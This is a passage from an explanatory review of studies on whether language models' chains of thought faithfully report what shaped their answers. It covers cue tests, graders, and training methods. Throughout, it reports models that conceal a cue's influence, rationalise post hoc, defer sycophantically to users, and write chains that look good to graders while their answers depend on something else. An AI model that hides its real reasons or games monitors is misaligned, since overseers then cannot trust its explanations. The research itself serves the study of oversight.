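Zaman and Srivastava then gave the failed chains other tests, including the ellipsis test and an unlearning test. In the unlearning test, they train the model further to make it less likely to produce one step of the chain, then ask the question again without a chain. The chain passes if unlearning any single step changes the answer. The table pools their counts across questions and cues.

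| Model | Failed chains given the ellipsis test | Passed | Failed chains given the unlearning test | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,570 | 24% | 3,155 | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 745 | 41% | 400 | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 273 | 48% | 122 | 77% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 890 | 4% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning model) | 587 | 26% | not tested | not tested |

More than half of the eligible chains from the two smaller Llama models passed the unlearning test, but almost none of the chains from the largest model passed the ellipsis test. The Llama 3 8B figures also cover few of its chains, because only 273 of the 2,503 that failed the cue test were suitable for the ellipsis test. Most of the others were empty or contained only repeated end markers.

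Chance probably accounts for some of the passes. The researchers chose unlearning settings that could change up to 5% of the model's answers to unrelated questions. If each step had a 5% chance of changing the answer by accident, about 23% of five-step chains would pass even if none of their steps were relevant. That is close to Gemma's pass rate but far below the Llama models' rates.

The two tests also cover different chains. The unlearning test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without a chain, while a chain fails the ellipsis test if the answer stays the same without it. Neither test checks whether the chain accounts for the cue, so a chain could pass either one and still mislead someone about the professor's influence.

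### Looking for a mention in more samples

If a model sometimes mentions a cue and sometimes leaves it out, sampling more chains should eventually produce a mention. Zaman and Srivastava measure this with faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k chains reports the cue's influence:

faithful@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

n is the number of sampled chains that end in the cued answer, and c is the number of those that report the cue's influence. The result was averaged over questions, with 128 chains sampled for each.

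For the professor's opinion, faithful@16 was close to 90% for Gemma but below 50% for the two smaller Llama models. For metadata and black squares, the score generally rose little with more samples, except in Qwen3-32B. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase for the professor's opinion as evidence that single chains were often incomplete rather than unfaithful.

However, faithful@k rises with k whenever some chains report the cue and others don't. Suppose 40 chains end in the cued answer and four of them report the cue. Faithful@1 is 10%, but faithful@16 is 88%. A user who reads one of these chains still has a 90% chance of seeing no mention of the cue.

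The flat curves for metadata and black squares may show only that the models almost never report those cues. The measure also does not test whether short chains omit cues for lack of space, because it increases the number of chains, not their length.

Errors by the grading model could also inflate faithful@k. Zaman and Srivastava checked that model by labelling 100 chains by hand. Their percentages imply that 16 chains reported the cue's influence. The grader identified 5 of these and wrongly counted 9 of the other 84 as reporting it. If it made such errors independently on every sample, faithful@16 would be about 84% even if no chain ever reported the cue. The grader can't have made errors at that rate for metadata or black squares, since faithful@k stayed low for those cues. It may have made more errors when a chain mentioned the professor without relying on the professor's opinion.

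### Does the cue act through the chain?

An unmentioned cue can affect an answer directly, or it can change the chain, which then changes the answer. The blogger Nostalgebraist points out in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) that Turpin and colleagues' experiments tested and ruled out a simple picture in which the question affects the answer only through the chain. Causal mediation analysis estimates how much of the effect takes each route.

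Zaman and Srivastava did this by combining prompts and chains from different runs:

direct effect = p(cued prompt, original chain) − p(original prompt, original chain)

indirect effect = p(original prompt, cued chain) − p(original prompt, original chain)

Each p is the probability of the cued answer. In the tank example, suppose B has a probability of 5% with the original prompt and chain. Adding the plumber's line but keeping the original chain raises it to 15%, a direct effect of 10 points. Keeping the original prompt but swapping in the chain that ignored the leak raises it from 5% to 85%, an indirect effect of 80 points. Most of the plumber's influence would then pass through a chain that never mentions the plumber.

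Chains that didn't mention the professor had a clear indirect effect in all three smaller models. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata, and the indirect effect for black squares. For Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of metadata was negative, meaning that its chains lowered the probability of the cued answer.

A positive indirect effect doesn't rule out post hoc reasoning. Even if the model settled on B as soon as it read the plumber's line, a chain ending with "so the answer is B" would still make B more likely with that line removed.

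### Reasoning the model can't skip

A model can use most planted cues without writing out its reasoning, but it may have to write some out for harder tasks. A reader who replied to *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Chen, Benton and colleagues' paper, argues that a model has to write down some of its reasoning if a task takes more steps than it can complete while computing a single token.

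A more complicated cue makes the difference clearer. Instead of naming an option, the cue could be an instruction to multiply 3,847 by 644, add up the digits of the product and divide the sum by 4, with remainders 0, 1, 2 and 3 standing for A, B, C and D. The product is 2,477,468, its digits add up to 38, and the remainder is 2, so the cue points to C. If a model can't do this without writing, the cue can change its answer only if some of the calculation appears in its chain. A chain with no trace of the calculation would then be good evidence that the model didn't use the cue.

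That inference requires a separate test of what the model can do without a chain of thought. A stronger model might do the calculation without writing it down, and some models might write intermediate results in a form that readers don't recognise. The LessWrong reply includes no experiment to support its argument, so it doesn't establish how often models write down the steps they need.

Barez and colleagues similarly write that the chain of thought may be part of the computation in hard problems, but that a model could also switch between using its chain and writing one that doesn't affect its answer. They suggest judging faithfulness task by task.

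A chain is therefore better evidence about reasoning that the model must write out to reach its answer than about influences that can act without being written down. Both can affect the same answer. In the tank example, the chain shows the division that led to B but omits the plumber's line that led the model to ignore the leak. An applicant's name can influence a hiring decision without any written reasoning, so the need for written steps on hard problems gives little reassurance about hiring decisions.

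### Changing the grader

Researchers who look for mentions of a cue still have to decide what counts as a mention. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) compared the two graders from the 12-model experiment with a keyword search alone. The search gave an overall rate of 74.4%, compared with 69.7% from Claude Sonnet 4 and 82.6% from keywords combined with a panel of three models. The 74.4% figure is doubtful, because Young's rates for the individual cues average about 82%.

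The other two graders disagreed most about the professor's opinion. In the table, κ (Cohen's kappa) measures their agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Cue | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Claim about a previous answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
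| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Answer from a grading system | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| Answer from a stolen key | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

When the cue was the professor's opinion, the graders agreed on 56.5% of chains, but chance alone would have produced 53.7% agreement, given how often each grader found an acknowledgement. In 883 cases, only the keywords and panel credited the chain with acknowledging the cue, and the reverse happened in two.

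The disagreement is mainly about chains in which the model mentions the professor but then argues independently for the same option. Young considers both verdicts defensible. But the experiment kept only answers that had moved to the cued option, so the professor probably influenced most of them. A chain in which the model claims to have reached the cued option independently may be more misleading than one that doesn't mention the professor.

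The choice of grader also changed the models' rankings. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first when graded by the keywords and panel but seventh when graded by Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Some of the disagreement may come from how much the graders could read. Young reports in *Lie to Me* that the panel received at most 4,000 characters of each thinking text, while Claude received up to 8,000.

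### Comparing tests with human labels

Human labels don't clearly settle which test is right. Shen and colleagues built *FaithCoT-Bench* around 1,183 chains from four models, covering logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts judged each chain and marked about a third of them unfaithful. Their final agreement was high (κ between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the subject), but it was measured after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. It therefore doesn't show how often two people would agree independently.

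The experts couldn't observe the models' internal reasoning either, so they looked for visible signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. They would probably mark the tank chain as unfaithful because it leaves out the leak, even though the faulty calculation produced the answer. They would probably accept the chain in the earlier tin example, because its melting points are correct, its conclusion is sound, and nothing in it shows the professor's influence.

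The experts also marked 52% of the chains with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers. Wrong answers may have worse explanations, but a visible mistake could also make an expert more suspicious of the whole chain.

Shen and colleagues compared eleven detection methods with these labels using the F1 score. It combines precision (the share of flagged chains that the experts also marked unfaithful) with recall (the share of chains marked unfaithful that the method flagged):

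F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaged over the 16 combinations of model and subject, random guessing scored 32 out of 100. Stopping the chain early scored 41, and inserting mistakes scored 45. A language model that read the whole chain and judged its faithfulness scored 62. It averaged 72 for the two small open models but only 52 for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The reader's higher score doesn't make it a better test of what caused the answer. It sees the same text as the experts, so it can find the same visible signs. Tests that change the chain measure something else, and they could score low because the labels miss it. Shen and colleagues leave it to future work to check whether the visible signs match what happens inside the model.

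### When a changed step shouldn't change the answer

Tests that insert mistakes also have a problem, because some mistakes don't matter. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) gives an example from a chain about wearing sandals in snow. The altered step describes snow as warm and sticky instead of cold and slippery. But the next step still warns that sandals in snow can leave your feet cold and wet, so a model that follows the chain will probably give the same answer.

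They rated such changes from 0 (no effect on the reasoning) to 3 (a clear shift of support to another option). A person rated 96 altered chains, and Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of the same chains correlated closely with the person's (0.89). A measure of how much the meaning of the text had changed had almost no correlation with the person's ratings (−0.06).

Le and colleagues then used Gemini to rate existing test data, which covered four question sets and chains from four models. More than half of the altered chains in every question set scored 0 or 1. For most models, fewer than 10% scored 3.

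Suppose 60 of 100 edits to a model's chain of thought are too weak to affect the argument and the other 40 are strong. A model that follows its chain perfectly should change its answer 40 times. A test that expects a new answer after every edit would give it a score of 40%, as though it had ignored its chain in the other 60 cases.

Le and colleagues therefore measure separately how often a model changes its answer after a strong change and how often it keeps its answer after a weak one. Changing the question generally affected answers more than changing the chain did. They caution that even a model that does well on both measures may not have reached its answer in the way its explanation describes.

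### Predicting the model's other answers

An explanation can also be useful if it helps people predict what a model will do next. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people and language models a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, along with another model's answer. The participants then predicted that model's answer to an altered question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. They did this first without the model's explanation and then with it.

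Explanations improved the predictions of both people and models. The table shows the average gain in accuracy for the two models that made predictions.

| Predictor | Gain from a chain of thought | Gain from an explanation written after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 30.2 points | 31.5 points |
| Stronger model | 14.9 points | 15.6 points |

An explanation written after the answer can't have helped produce it, but it was about as useful as a chain of thought for predicting the model's answers. Better predictions therefore don't show that an explanation is causally relevant in Barez and colleagues' sense. The explanation may supply facts that help the predictor work out the right answer, which the model being predicted often gives too.

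The gains may also come partly from the predicting models guessing more often when they had explanations. They could decline to answer for lack of information, and without explanations the weaker one was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of altered question. Random guesses would be right about half the time on yes-or-no questions, so it probably declined to answer some of them.

How well an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers also depends on which part of the prompt changes. A reader of the tank chain could predict that the model would ignore the leak for a 400-litre tank and answer 50 minutes, as long as the plumber's line stayed in the prompt. But the chain would not help them predict that the model would account for the leak again if that line were deleted.

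## Can training make explanations more faithful and answers more consistent?

Training can make explanations more faithful and answers more consistent to some extent, although the best results so far cover only particular kinds of cue. Suppose a professor's opinion changes a model's answer from lead to tin. A developer can try to train the model to ignore the opinion, which would restore the answer to lead and leave no influence for the chain of thought to report. The developer can instead try to train it to mention the influence, which would add the missing reason to the explanation but leave the answer at tin.

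### Training a model to ignore a cue

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, worked on the answer. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now an old model, and followed three steps:

1. The model answers a question that contains no cue and writes a chain of thought.
2. The researchers add a cue to the question, such as a user's suggestion that a certain option is right. They choose the option at random, so the cue is sometimes correct.
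3. They fine-tune the model (train it further) to respond to the cued question with the chain from the first step.

If the cue always pointed to a wrong answer, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggested. The method needs no answer key, because the model learns from its own chains of thought, including the mistaken ones. The researchers used 10,000 training pairs, half with bare answers instead of chains, and added 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other skills. They also trained a control model on its own responses to uncued questions.

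Training used only one kind of cue, but the tests covered nine. Most figures in the table show how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. The rows for "Are you sure?" and for the order of options show how often the answer changed.

| Cue | Before training | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
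| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Wrong answer inserted as the model's own | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Black squares marking an option | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Misleading pattern in the outcomes of bets | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Order of two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
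| Average of the eight unseen cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

Chua and colleagues report a 37% reduction on the unseen cues. Some of that came from further training of any kind, since the control improved too. The advantage over the control was a little under 30%. Varying the wording of the training cue also helped. The researchers used 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion, and with only one wording the reduction on unseen cues was 20%.

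The training had almost no effect on sensitivity to the order of options. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because changing the order adds no text that the model could learn to ignore.

Training did not make the model more likely to mention the cues that still influenced its answers. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 responses that followed a cue and found that most kinds of cue were never mentioned. When the cue was the user's suggestion, 4% of chains mentioned it before training and 0% afterwards. They still count the result as a gain in faithfulness, because someone who reads one chain can better predict what the model will do when the prompt contains a cue. Training on answers alone achieved most of the gain, lowering the average for unseen cues to 29.9%, which suggests that the method mainly makes answers more consistent.

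Whether a model should ignore a cue depends on how informative the cue is. The suggestions in training carried no information because the researchers chose them at random, but a real professor of metallurgy may well know the answer. A model that learned to disregard all advice would answer more consistently, but some of its answers would be worse.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that later methods train for consistency in a model's internal activations, or in how often it shows a behaviour. They also cite Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training can increase sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) in models built to study such faults. This may be because a model trained on its own behaviour also learns the flaws in that behaviour.

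### Training a model to admit a cue's influence

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) worked on the explanation instead, in *Verbalization Fine-Tuning Helps Language Models Verbalize Biases Learned in RL*. They looked for chains of thought in which a cue had changed the answer but a monitoring model had missed the cue's influence. A language model rewrote these chains to state that influence, and the researchers then trained the original model on the rewritten versions. However, a model trained only on such admissions could learn to say that every cue influenced its answer, including cues that had no effect.

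*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) also penalises false admissions. Suppose a model answers "tin" when the question includes the professor's line and "lead" when it doesn't. A second model, the simulator, reads the question (including the line), the chain and the answer, then predicts what the first model would answer without the line. If the chain only lists melting points, the simulator will probably predict "tin", when the correct prediction is "lead".

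The first model then rewrites its chain to include the influence, trying up to ten times, until the simulator correctly predicts lead. Training makes the model more likely to produce the successful chain and less likely to produce the original. If the professor's line had made no difference, a chain that gave it as the reason would cause the simulator to predict the wrong answer and would count as unfaithful.

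Hase and Potts score the result with the geometric mean of two rates:

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false alarm rate))

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies from the chain. The false alarm rate is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly attributes to the cue. If a model attributed every answer to the cue, both rates would be 100% and the G-mean would be 0.

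Training raised GPT-OSS-120B's average G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, recall reportedly rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Those figures imply a G-mean gain of about 58 points, more than the largest average gain of 48, so they may come from a different run or set of cues.

Training also worked better than prompting. On MMLU questions, it beat the best prompt by 25 points for Qwen3-235B, even though one of the prompts described the test. Raising GPT-OSS's reasoning effort made little difference, whereas Gema and colleagues had found that more effort led it to disclose users' preferences more often.

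Reinforcement learning with the same reward, but without rewritten chains, took more than ten hours to reach a score that rewriting reached in two. It also generalised less well, levelling off at about 67% on unseen cues, compared with 81% for rewriting. It lengthened the average chain from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged, so a chain can mention an influence without becoming longer.

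The improvement did not extend to every kind of influence:

- **Cues against an option.** Some cues marked an option as incorrect instead of recommending it. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57% on these, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for recommendations.
- **Related questions without cues.** Hase and Potts also trained models on questions altered in other ways, such as replacing "most" with "least". The simulator's accuracy improved by about 2 points at best, and on two of the four question sets this was because the answers became more predictable, not because the chains became more informative. There was no transfer between this training and training on cues.
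- **Accuracy.** The trained models typically lost 1–2 points of accuracy. Hase and Potts expect that adding a reward for correct answers would fix this.

They also compared their method with the one from Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, and report a gain of 27 points for their method and 5 for the earlier one. The comparison somewhat favours their method because it uses the G-mean, which penalises false alarms, while the earlier method aimed to improve recall.

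In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that their husband had saved for the morning, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, GPT-OSS noted the user's opinion in its chain of thought, then argued that the offence was minor and answered no, without admitting that the opinion had influenced it. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, but then admitted the influence, writing "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answered no.

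The new chain correctly shows that the model would have answered yes without the user's opinion. But the original model may never have judged the act wrong and then deferred to the user. Training may have taught it a new way to reach the same answer, in which it first writes its own judgement and then overrides it. The chain would then be faithful because training had changed the model's reasoning to match it, and it would reveal little about how the model reached the answer before training.

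### Should graders see the chain?

If a grader rewards the content of a model's chain of thought, the model may learn to write chains that score well while its answers still depend on something else. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra's chains, meaning that it was harder to tell from them what the model was doing. OpenAI also discussed keeping chains hidden from automated graders.

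Hiding the chain removes the model's direct incentive to make it look good but doesn't encourage completeness. Hase and Potts instead let the simulator read the chain. To limit the risk of rewarding chains that only look good, they compare the simulator's prediction with the model's actual answer, so a pleasant but misleading chain earns no reward. This check covers only the altered questions used in training.

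### Rewarding only correct answers

Reasoning models usually learn from rewards for correct final answers, and Basu and Chakraborty cite a finding that such training lowers faithfulness by 10–14 points. The original study is by Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*. They placed a flawed argument at the start of a model's thinking and let the model continue. A model passed on a question if it met three conditions:

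- Its original reasoning and answer agreed with each other.
- After the insertion, its reasoning and answer followed the flawed argument or explicitly identified what was wrong with it.
- The insertion changed the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer.

The researchers compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter models at different stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses.

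| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B, passed | Olmo-3-7B, passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 58.7% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

The 10–14 points are the differences between the second and fourth rows. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base MiMo model barely changed the pass rate, so rewarding correct answers doesn't always cause the harm. That comparison is less reliable, though, because the test excludes questions on which a model already agrees with the flawed argument, which left 69% of questions for the base model and only 54% after reinforcement learning.

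The test can also penalise good behaviour. A model that openly rejects the flawed argument and returns to its original answer meets the first two conditions but not the third, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Reinforcement learning might therefore lower the pass rate partly by making models better at correcting errors.

This is unlikely to account for most failures. Across twelve models, the most common fault was a break in the argument after the insertion. For example, a model might drop the flawed argument and reach a different conclusion without explaining why. A reader couldn't tell which part of that text the model had relied on.

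Han and colleagues suggest that the rewards are responsible, since they don't require a coherent path from reasoning to answer. When the researchers applied an open-source reward for reasoning steps to four distilled DeepSeek models, outputs with breaks in that path scored slightly higher on average than outputs without them (0.67 versus 0.63). Which kind scored higher varied between models, so the reward doesn't seem to have depended on these breaks.

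*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found a similar result in models that read images. The share of responses with a correct chain that matched the answer generally fell during reinforcement learning. The paper's remedy was to give credit only when the answer was correct and the chain supported it. This rewards agreement between the chain and the answer, which a model could also achieve by writing a good argument for an answer it had already chosen.

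A lower faithfulness score doesn't always mean a less faithful chain of thought. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), a Llama model trained with reinforcement learning had one of the lowest scores. The paper suggests this was because the model had started to discuss several viewpoints, which made its main position harder for the grader to identify.

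Basu and Chakraborty's own step-removal tests led them to credit reinforcement learning with making reasoning genuine. But they compared different models, not one model before and after training, and their division of the models into those trained this way and the others has two problems:

- xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode. Basu and Chakraborty put it in the other group because of how it behaved in their tests, which makes the argument partly circular.
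- Their two DeepSeek-R1 models have 32 and 70 billion parameters, the sizes of distilled versions that learned by imitating R1's chains. Their high scores fit Lewis-Lim and colleagues' finding that distilled models depend heavily on their chains, and say little about reinforcement learning.

Chen, Benton and colleagues provide better evidence of a benefit because they followed the same training over time. They found a modest early gain in how often chains mentioned cues. Together, the studies support the view that rewards for correct answers don't reliably make chains faithful, a weaker claim than either side makes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) puts that conclusion in its title, and *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) draws much the same conclusion from earlier work.

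Basu and Chakraborty propose rewarding a model when removing a step from its chain of thought changes its answer. This could make the model fragile, since it would lose reward for recovering from a missing step. They tried the idea on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 200 arithmetic problems, but their results table gives the average reward, which doesn't show whether the chains became more faithful.

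### Training chains written from known answers

Developers often have questions with good answers but no reasoning to train on, so they give a model both the question and the answer and ask it to write a chain of thought connecting them. The training data then contains post hoc reasoning. A student model trained on these chains later has to write its own without being given the answer.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measure how much a known answer shapes such a chain. One measure counts the answer's distinctive words in the chain, and another calculates how much the chain raises the answer's probability. A third compares the model's uncertainty about each token of the chain with and without the answer in view:

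T = (1/n) Σ [H(token | question, chain so far) − H(token | question, answer, chain so far)]

H is entropy and n is the number of tokens in the chain. If the average entropy per token is 1.5 bits without the answer and 1.1 bits with it, T is 0.4 bits per token. A higher T means that knowing the answer did more to determine what the model wrote next.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end reduced the overlap in words, which made the chain look more independent of the answer. But T increased, meaning that the chain depended on the answer more. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who try not to think of something and have to keep it in mind to avoid it. The comparison is suggestive, but T measures only the dependence, so it can't show whether the model was monitoring itself in this way.

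Their alternative is to write an outline first, with steps labelled "plan", "infer" or "check", that describes each step without giving its result, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full chain from the outline. All three measures fell, even though the answer stayed visible throughout. A student model that learned to write such outlines performed up to 10 points better than students trained on chains that hid the answer. This suggests that the chains taught more useful reasoning, but it doesn't establish that the student's own chains are faithful.

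The rewritten chains in Hase and Potts' method are also post hoc, because the model writes them after it has answered. But unlike chains written only to justify a known answer, the method checks them against the model's behaviour on another question.

Training on explanations can also make a model's answers firmer for reasons unrelated to the explanations' content. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rate conversations for qualities such as naturalness. Training on ratings with explanations worked better than training on ratings alone in all 18 comparisons, and the final predictions were more concentrated. Some explanations made of random words also helped, provided they shared vocabulary with the real ones. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra text keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely.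 They also say the trained models deliberate more before deciding, but the benefit from random words makes that harder to believe.

### Optimising consistency directly

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train for consistency across related prompts instead of grading each response separately. They call this self-consistency, although they don't mean majority voting over chains. A function φ compares responses to related prompts and gives 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they aren't. Training then maximises

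L + λ × E[φ]

L is an ordinary training score, such as one for helpfulness, E[φ] is the average consistency, and λ sets how much consistency counts. In consistency training against cues, for example, φ compares responses to prompts with and without the user's opinion.

For chains of thought, let p be a prompt, c the chain and a the answer. A second prompt, p′, changes something that the chain presented as decisive, and a′ is the model's answer to it. Pres and colleagues treat the chain as faithful if both answers match what its reasoning implies:

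φ = 1[a and a′ both match what c implies] − 1

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If a model rejects a loan and the reason in its chain of thought is that the applicant's income is too low, raising the income should lead to approval.

A model can pass a consistency test by giving the same wrong reason every time. Suppose it approves applicants from northern postcodes, rejects those from southern ones and always cites income. Rewording an application changes neither the decision nor the reason, so an inconsistency measure φ that compares responses to reworded prompts is always 0, a perfect score.

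The condition for chains is harder to satisfy. If p′ raises a southern applicant's income from £30,000 to £50,000 and leaves the postcode unchanged, the model still rejects the application and φ is −1. But if northern applicants usually earn more, and the program that writes p′ tries to keep applications realistic, it may change the postcode along with the income. The model then approves the new application, φ is 0, and training rewards the false explanation.

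Even a carefully written p′ can fail to reveal that a chain has left out a factor. Suppose the model approves only applicants with both a high income and a northern postcode. It rejects a northern applicant who earns £30,000, and its chain cites only income. Raising the income leads to approval, so the chain passes, even though the model would reject a southern applicant with the higher income. Pres and colleagues build p′ from the factors mentioned in the chain, so their condition doesn't test the ones left out.

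They acknowledge that consistency alone doesn't guarantee transparency or honesty, and that a model could satisfy φ with answers too cautious to be useful. They recommend keeping an ordinary training objective alongside the consistency objective, and argue that a deceptive explanation becomes harder to maintain as the range of related prompts grows. In the loan example, that range would have to include applications that differ only in postcode, and a developer would think to add those only if they already suspected that postcodes mattered.
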